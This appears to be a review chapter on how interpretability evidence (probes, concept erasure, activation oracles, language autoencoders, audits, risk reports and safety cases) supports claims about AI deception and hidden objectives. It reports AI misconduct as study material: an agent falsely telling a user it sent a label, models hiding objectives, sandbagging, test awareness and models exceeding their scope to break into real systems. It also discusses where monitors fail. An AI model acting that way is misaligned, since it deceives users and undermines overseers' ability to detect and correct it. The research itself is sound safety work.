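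Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large neural network probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points. A linear probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, so its result is much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

Selectivity still doesn't show whether the model uses the property. In the language model BERT, linear probes identify parts of speech best from the earlier layers. But *LEACE* (2023) reports that removing this information from one layer at a time had little effect on BERT's predictions up to layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11, so probe accuracy didn't indicate where the information mattered most.

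### Erasing a concept

LEACE, the method used in that experiment, comes with a theorem that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including the one logistic regression uses.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If all the classes share the same average, always guessing the predictor's output at that average would do at least as well as the predictor itself.

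To make the averages equal, LEACE edits each activation x:

r(x) = x − W<sup>+</sup>PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the edit removes a single direction. Among edits of the form Ax + b that satisfy the condition, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, but its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

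The theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activations is always 0 for honest responses and is −1 or 1, equally often, for deceptive ones. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the number zero weight, but the rule "deceptive if the absolute value exceeds 0.5" is always right. Even a linear classifier, "deceptive if the number exceeds 0.5", is right 75% of the time if the classes are equally common. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to convex losses and so does not cover accuracy.

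*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on new data. And because the method forces a logistic-regression probe to perform at chance on the fitting data, that result is not evidence that the erasure succeeded.

The concept can also remain linearly readable within subgroups. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is strongly associated with a diagnosis of a collapsed lung. For illustration, suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one, and that erasure leaves the following values:

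| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0 |

Both columns average 0.2, so the condition holds. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell exactly who has a tube. He and colleagues prove that if the concept and the diagnosis are associated, no edit can block linear prediction of the concept both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal about the diagnosis. In their experiments on real X-rays, the tube was still detectable within diagnoses after LEACE.

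Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept, but it may overstate how much the model relies on it. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of Pythia-12B raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.63. Guessing tokens by their frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should not do worse than that, so the erasure probably damaged other computations as well.

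### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported results for a probe they had trained on honest and deceptive instructions. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probe distinguished honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even at those rates, if only 100 of every million responses were deceptive, about 99% of the probe's flags would be false alarms.

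Natarajan and colleagues found that the same recipe worked much worse across ten datasets on Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table compares the original recipe with the best of these probes.

| Dataset | AUC, original recipe | AUC, best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
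| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the known-facts dataset, the original probe did worse than chance because it usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, a system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX anyway, and the probe flagged it as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

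The best single probe for all ten datasets raised the average AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's probe by its score on the test data. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the probe matched to that type beat the original recipe for 12 of the 16 types.

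They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train probes for those. This is sensible for known threats, but an auditor who wants to rule out deception in general can't list every kind in advance.

Most of the loss came from the change in distribution. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore contain enough information to separate the honest and deceptive examples in those datasets, but a probe trained on simple facts often fails to separate them. Training or selecting a model against a probe's score can weaken the probe further, because this rewards deception that the probe misses as much as it rewards honesty.

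### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agents face pressure to misreport what they did, such as a notice threatening their future use or a file that won't open. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original name and told the user it had sent the printable label.

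The table shows how many deceptive runs the probes caught. Falsification means making an explicit false claim. The combined detector also detects concealment and evasive wording, and raises an alarm if any of its three probes crosses its threshold.

| Detector | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
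| Combined | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.979 and still catch fewer than one in five deceptive runs under a strict false-positive limit, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. The few honest cases with the highest scores determine the threshold under that limit, and here they scored higher than most of the deceptive runs.

The false-positive rates also understate how often an honest run would be flagged. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false positives per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs at least once. The true figure is probably lower, since turns in the same run resemble each other.

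The sample is also small. Catching 21 of 37 deceptive runs is consistent with a true detection rate of about 40% to 73%. Even the perfect score at 5% is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 8%, with 95% confidence.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes, but doing so can lower the detection rate. The combined detector caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs at 5% false positives, while the falsification probe alone caught all 37 of its targets. One likely reason is that each extra probe adds false alarms, so all of the probes need stricter thresholds to stay within the 5% limit.

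### Where the labels come from

Every performance figure for a deception probe depends on how deception is defined in its examples. The instruction method labels a response as deceptive if the prompt instructed the model to deceive, even when the words are identical to those in the honest version. These labels are easy to produce, but the probe may learn to recognise role-play. MASK, the source of several datasets in Natarajan and colleagues' tests, first elicits the model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of lying, if the stated belief is genuine.

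Zhang and colleagues use a language model as a judge to compare an agent's report with the record of what the agent saw and did. The judge votes three times on each run, and honest reports of failure don't count as deception. These labels describe misleading behaviour but don't establish whether the agent intended to mislead.

Their probe also read a different model's activations. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model instead of the agents that wrote the reports. The result therefore shows that a model reading the full transcript represents something that predicts the judge's verdict. It is not evidence that a probe could detect deception from the deceiving model's own activations, and the probe may fail if nothing in the transcript indicates the lie.

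Researchers can build a deception detector from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labelled examples by choosing features whose descriptions mention deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which automatically labelled SAE features did poorly at detecting deception. This is unsurprising, because a probe can use whichever direction best separates the examples, while an SAE detector needs a suitable feature that has been labelled correctly.

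### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They insert an activation v at a placeholder token by changing the oracle's own activation h there to

h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

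This keeps the direction of v but discards its length, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one in the same direction.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

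These are real improvements on hard tasks, but the oracle still got the secret word wrong in most cases. Karvonen and colleagues say that it often guesses wrong and isn't trained to express uncertainty.

A right answer may not come from the model's deeper internal state either. The oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or it might use its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tests where reconstructing the text doesn't help, and the released oracles were at or near chance on all of them. For example, when asked what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The paper recommends checking how well an oracle does without any activations, which serves a similar purpose to a control task for a probe.

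In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this poor record to how the oracles were scored. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle that nearly always answered "no" had an accuracy of 50%, but its relative preference for "yes" was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. However, the oracles they trained further on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

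Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify its more reliable answers. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new task, because an oracle with a consistent bias will give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

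### Explanations scored by reconstruction

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, mostly avoid this requirement. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. After a warm-up on summaries of the input, the two train together to minimise the average of

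|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The trained versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This score can't bound how much of the text is false, because the loss depends on the text only through R(z). If "the passage mentions King Jungjong" and "the passage mentions King Sejong" lead to the same reconstruction, they get the same score, even if only one is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

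Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not force the text to be faithful. They found that the text made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several positions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

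Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing individual claims in its explanations with false alternatives. The explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but he could detect an effect on reconstruction from only about 2% of the specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses many real dependencies, and it doesn't mean the other claims were false. In small synthetic experiments, where he knew the truth exactly, some pairs of models developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their larger models, where paraphrasing the explanations barely affected reconstruction.

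The text can still reflect something that affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of how Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They converted the difference between the two texts into a change in the model's activations, and the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored a text by how well it predicts the whole range of activations that fit it, rather than a single activation. This slowed the growth of false claims in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewards true claims and penalises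 false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but applying the reward throughout training made the explanations vague.

The judge can check only claims that can be verified from the input text, such as which king it mentions. An auditor usually wants to know what the model was planning or why it made an error, and there is rarely a known answer to check those explanations against. Bazzani and Mossing built one test with a known answer. They gave Qwen3-8B misleading hints on multiple-choice questions, then removed the hints to see which wrong answers had depended on them. Neither their improvements to the autoencoder nor training beyond the first 100 steps made it better at identifying those cases. On two other tests, about the period of a book and the method behind a maths answer, longer training made the explanations less useful even as reconstruction kept improving.

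Like a probe, an oracle or autoencoder can have a statistical guarantee for questions with known answers. Nobody has defined an error measure that could be bounded for open-ended accounts of what a model is thinking, so these accounts are heuristics that an auditor has to check by other means.

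## How interpretability evidence has been used in audits and risk reports

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps an audit by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Audits of real models are harder to judge, because nobody can check afterwards whether the auditors missed something.

### An objective planted on purpose

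In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One invented bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

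Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The SAEs were useful mainly for generating leads, and the evidence for the teams' conclusions came from the training documents and the model's behaviour. For example, some SAE features responded to text about reward models. A team that noticed them could read the matching documents and check whether the model behaved as the documents described.

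The exercise shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but not how much the weights helped. The three teams that had the weights also had the training data, which described the biases in plain English. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

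### Auditing agents and benchmarks

Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model along with interpretability and data-analysis tools. A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

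Repeating an investigation helps less when nobody knows the answer. If ten independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one report was correct, but an auditor would still have to work out which reports were correct.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only prompts and answers. The most effective black-box tools used a second language model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

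Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not make the agent more successful. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well this agent used each tool, and a skilled person might get more out of the white-box tools. The result is still a reason not to judge an audit tool by its standalone test score.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found black-box methods hard to beat. The models it studies have learned a secret, such as the user's gender, and act on it but deny knowing it. White-box tools helped, but the strongest methods overall were prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

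These comparisons use an exact record of successes on models with known secrets. An auditor could turn such a record into a statistical guarantee for new models drawn from the same collection, but the guarantee would not cover a commercial model, which comes from outside it. The AuditBench results show that this matters, because success depended on how the models were trained. Behaviours planted using synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted using demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made both harder. Nobody knows which of these an accidental hidden objective would resemble.

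The success rate also determines how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit finds such objectives 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 6%. If the audit instead finds such objectives 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Researchers can measure this success rate, which statisticians call the power of the test, for an objective they planted, but they have to guess it for an unknown one.

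### What developers have learned from their models' internals

Developers have used internal evidence most directly to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one such investigation. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Researchers found internal representations related to fake or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed these representations during the tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

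The conclusion depended on the intervention, because the unmodified model's answers could not have shown how it would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Researchers measured exactly how much the misbehaviour rate changed on each test when they suppressed each direction, but the claim that the direction represents "awareness of being tested" was a heuristic. Supporting that claim requires a control in which researchers suppress unrelated directions by the same amount.

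The 43% that Anthropic later reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts in which test awareness was linked to a choice, so it does not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The Sonnet experiment addressed that question, but only for the tests that Anthropic ran.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study how training a model to give bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. They found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. This steering confirmed that the direction found with the SAE can control the behaviour. The researchers had caused the misalignment themselves, so they knew which models to compare, whereas an auditor with one finished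 model usually has no matching model to compare it with.

Google has used internal evidence for a more routine purpose, spotting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for harmful cybersecurity requests often failed when the inputs changed from short texts to long ones. Better probe designs reduced the problem, and the work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Such a probe classifies each request, and Google can check samples of the results against the text of the requests, but it has no comparable way to check a probe designed to detect a model's hidden intentions.

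### What the first risk reports relied on

A risk report has to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is an absence claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

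Anthropic's Summer 2025 pilot sabotage risk report rests on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it is unreliable at long, complex tasks; it can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) groups the public evidence into seven categories, including capability tests, an alignment audit, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and observations of deployed models. Interpretability is not a separate category.

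METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning, where evidence from a model's internals would be most useful. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would leave clear signs if it tried to deceive people during complex work. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a simple misaligned goal, or the thought that it is being tested, to act on it. Opus 4 could therefore be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

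Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by appearing weak, because people would then give it fewer opportunities. METR thought such a model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity. The case for low risk depends heavily on what the model can't do, and a poor test score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if it might be hiding it.

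METR had unusually good access for this review. It received the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from the alignment assessments, and it questioned key employees. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues. The final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

METR again received an unredacted report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought that more analysis would improve some parts.

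### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more capable systems, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, none directly about a feature, probe or circuit. Evidence from model internals could support one of them, most naturally through the alignment assessment that Anthropic cites as evidence against "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning serious bad behaviour across many situations that no one has noticed.

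The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the others. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Without them, serious misalignment would probably have left visible signs, so the absence of such signs is evidence against serious misalignment. That absence is much less informative if the models do have these capabilities. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than it believes.

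The argument also relies on repeated attempts. A model that wanted to cause harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its models, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one and respond. If monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage at all, repeated attempts of that kind don't make detection more likely.

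Much of this monitoring depends on text that the models write. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights the risk report's disclosures that training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, and that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had once run unmonitored. Grading pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. A method that reads activations might still work when the written reasoning has become misleading, which is a strong reason to want one. However, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

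### Incidents that behaviour revealed

The most serious evidence of misaligned behaviour in 2026 came from models' actions. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts when it published its August risk report, so the report's claim about known misalignment omitted an important case.

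In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. By September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

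Anthropic's search for further cases shows how hard it is to support a claim of absence, even with complete records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

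The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but only weakly limits how many others it could have missed. Even if those four were a random sample of all incidents, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that finds only 47% of all incidents. The four were probably easier to find than average, since earlier searches had already found them.

### METR's review of October 2026

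*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the August argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They were much more critical of the methods, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed, which is again a problem of statistical power. Suppose a safe model would always get a "low" risk rating, and a dangerous one would get it 80% of the time. The rating then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.25, so a reader who started at even odds should end up about 56%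 confident that it is safe.

Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but rely on different evidence. Anthropic's argument draws on the absence of observed misalignment, while METR's agreement is based mostly on what the models can't yet do. METR's reason will weaken as models improve, even if their alignment stays the same. It also depends on the models not hiding their abilities, and METR had raised the possibility a year earlier that models might do so.

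Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR's 2025 reviewers had interviewed staff and seen sample data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

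## Which audit and safety-case claims each kind of evidence supports

Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but for different reasons. A safety case makes such differences easier to see, because it sets out the claims, the evidence and the argument that connects them.

### How a safety case fits together

In the claims–argument–evidence format, the main claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest claims rest on evidence. Each step needs a warrant, a reason to think the support offered is enough to establish the claim. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step. For example, if a probe's accuracy is used to support a claim about deception, one defeater is that the probe may have learned to recognise role-play instead.

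Strong evidence can't support a safety claim if the reasoning that connects them is bad. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind argues that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that test results show Gemini lacks at least one of these. It argues that this much stealth is necessary because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs.

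The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These accidents refute the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, and better test results for Gemini would not change that. The accidents don't prove, however, that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved.

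### A sample argument about hidden objectives

Suppose an auditor has a probe that detects hidden objectives in models where researchers planted them. The auditor runs it on 3,000 randomly sampled responses from a new model's use inside the company, and it flags none. The table shows the steps in the argument from this result to the claim that the model has no hidden objective.

| Step | Premise it needs | Does the measurement supply it? |
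|---|---|---|
| The probe flagged none of these 3,000 responses | The records are accurate | Yes |
| It would flag fewer than 0.1% of responses from the same source | The responses are independent, and nobody used them to adjust the probe | Yes, with 95% confidence, if the auditor controlled the sampling |
| A hidden objective is active in very few of those responses | The probe can detect this model's objective, if it has one | **No** |
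| No hidden objective influences those responses | "Very few" means none, and an objective can't influence a response without activating what the probe detects | **No** |
| None will influence responses after release | Release brings no new triggers or other relevant changes | **No** |
| The model has no hidden objective | An objective that never influences a response does not count as one | **No**, this is a choice of definition |

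Most of the argument therefore rests on premises that need other evidence. If the probe catches 90% of the responses in which the objective is active, such responses make up less than about 0.11% of the total. If it catches only 10%, the limit rises to 1%, and if it can't detect this objective at all, its results set no limit. A service that produces a million responses a day could have 1,100 affected responses a day at a rate of 0.11%.

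In his sketch of a safety case based on interpretability, Roger Grosse tries to supply some of the missing premises. The developer would find features for things such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, monitor those features during deployment, and withdraw the model if they activated more than a handful of times. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how the developer would find them. Dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and the safety case requires that these features almost never occur in normal use. The developer would have to learn them from other data, perhaps from transcripts of harmful behaviour or from a model prompted to misbehave, and hope that they transfer to deployment.

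Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this transfer is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it. A reply defending the sketch accepts that finding the features is an open problem. Experiments that remove a feature have a similar limit. They can show that sabotage in the test models depended on the feature, but another model might commit sabotage without it.

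### What an auditor could sign

Audit claims need different amounts of support. Changing a component and measuring the result is enough to show that the component affects one output. A claim that a circuit is sufficient must also state the inputs and the patching scheme. Putting a limit on a monitor's miss rate requires labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and claiming that something is absent requires a search or proof that covers the claim's full scope.

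The table gives sample wording for each type of claim, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Claim | Method | Kind of evidence | Wording an auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component affects this output | Activation patching | Exact measurement | "Replacing this head's output changed the answer on 180 of these 200 prompt pairs." |
| A component affects this output | Attribution patching | Heuristic | "We used gradient estimates to choose which heads to patch." |
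| A circuit suffices on these inputs | ACDC, then a test on new prompts | Statistical guarantee | "The circuit matched the model's answer on all 1,000 new prompts. With 95% confidence, it disagrees on fewer than 0.3% of such prompts under this patching scheme." |
| A circuit suffices on these inputs | Verified circuit | Certified bound | "If no pixel of this image changes by more than 0.01, the circuit's score for the correct digit stays within 2 of the network's." |
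| An algorithm predicts the effect of swaps | Causal abstraction | Statistical guarantee | "The algorithm predicted the output for 95% of 2,000 random swaps. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between 92% and 98%." |
| A monitor misses at most a stated share | Probe with a fixed threshold | Statistical guarantee | "The probe missed none of 300 independent deceptive responses. With 95% confidence, it misses at most 1% of responses from this source. It flagged 2% of honest ones." |
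| A property is present | SAE feature, confirmed by intervention | Heuristic lead, then exact measurement | "Strengthening this direction made the model insert vulnerabilities in 40 of 50 coding tasks, compared with 1 of 50 for a random direction." |
| A property is absent over a defined range | Compact proof | Certified bound | "The model is wrong on at most 4.7% of all 16.8 million possible inputs." |
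| A large model has no hidden objective | SAE search, probe or activation oracle | Heuristic | "Our search found no sign of a hidden objective. This does not establish that the model has none." |

A claim based on a statistical guarantee has to specify the source of the examples, because a reader may otherwise apply the guarantee to every use of the model. It should also specify the model version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold.

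Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, an auditor tests a system from outside for a few weeks and might report that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This wording is accurate because the auditor has searched for the ability but has not shown that it is absent. At the second level, auditors spend months checking samples of the company's own tests and using some access to model internals to look for deliberate underperformance.

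Audits include comprehensive interpretability research only at the third level, where auditors have full access to all models over several years. Brundage and colleagues thought this might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in it. Greater access makes it harder for a company to mislead an auditor and lets the auditor run more methods. It doesn't strengthen a method's guarantee, so searching an SAE dictionary is still a heuristic even when the auditor has all the weights.

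### Why absence claims need coverage

A presence claim can start from a heuristic because the experiment that confirms it doesn't depend on where the idea came from. In the table's example, an automatic label might have suggested that a direction was related to insecure code, and the 40 vulnerabilities would still be real even if that label were inaccurate.

The auditor should claim only that changing this direction can make the model insert vulnerabilities, because that is all the experiment showed. Barez and colleagues call this kind of result much weaker than precisely identifying the mechanism behind a behaviour. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, the auditor would also have to test how the model behaves without it.

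One overlooked case can make an absence claim false, so the search has to cover both the model and the inputs. Suppose a model has a hidden objective with a 50% chance of being active on at least one test input, the auditor's dictionary has a 40% chance of containing a matching feature, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising that feature. If these chances are independent, the search finds the objective only 16% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

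A proof can cover every input, but only for a property that someone has defined mathematically, such as "the circuit's score stays within 2 of the network's." A faster verifier would not make it possible to prove that "the model has no hidden objective," because no one has defined that property mathematically.

Developers can sometimes replace an absence claim with one that is easier to support. The Gemini case rests on the claim that the model is unable to cause severe harm, so it doesn't require proof that the model's goals are good. In a control argument, developers try to show that monitoring and restrictions would keep the risk low whatever the model's goals are. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, this makes safety depend on how people deploy the model. Interpretability can still contribute, for example through a probe with a measured miss rate.

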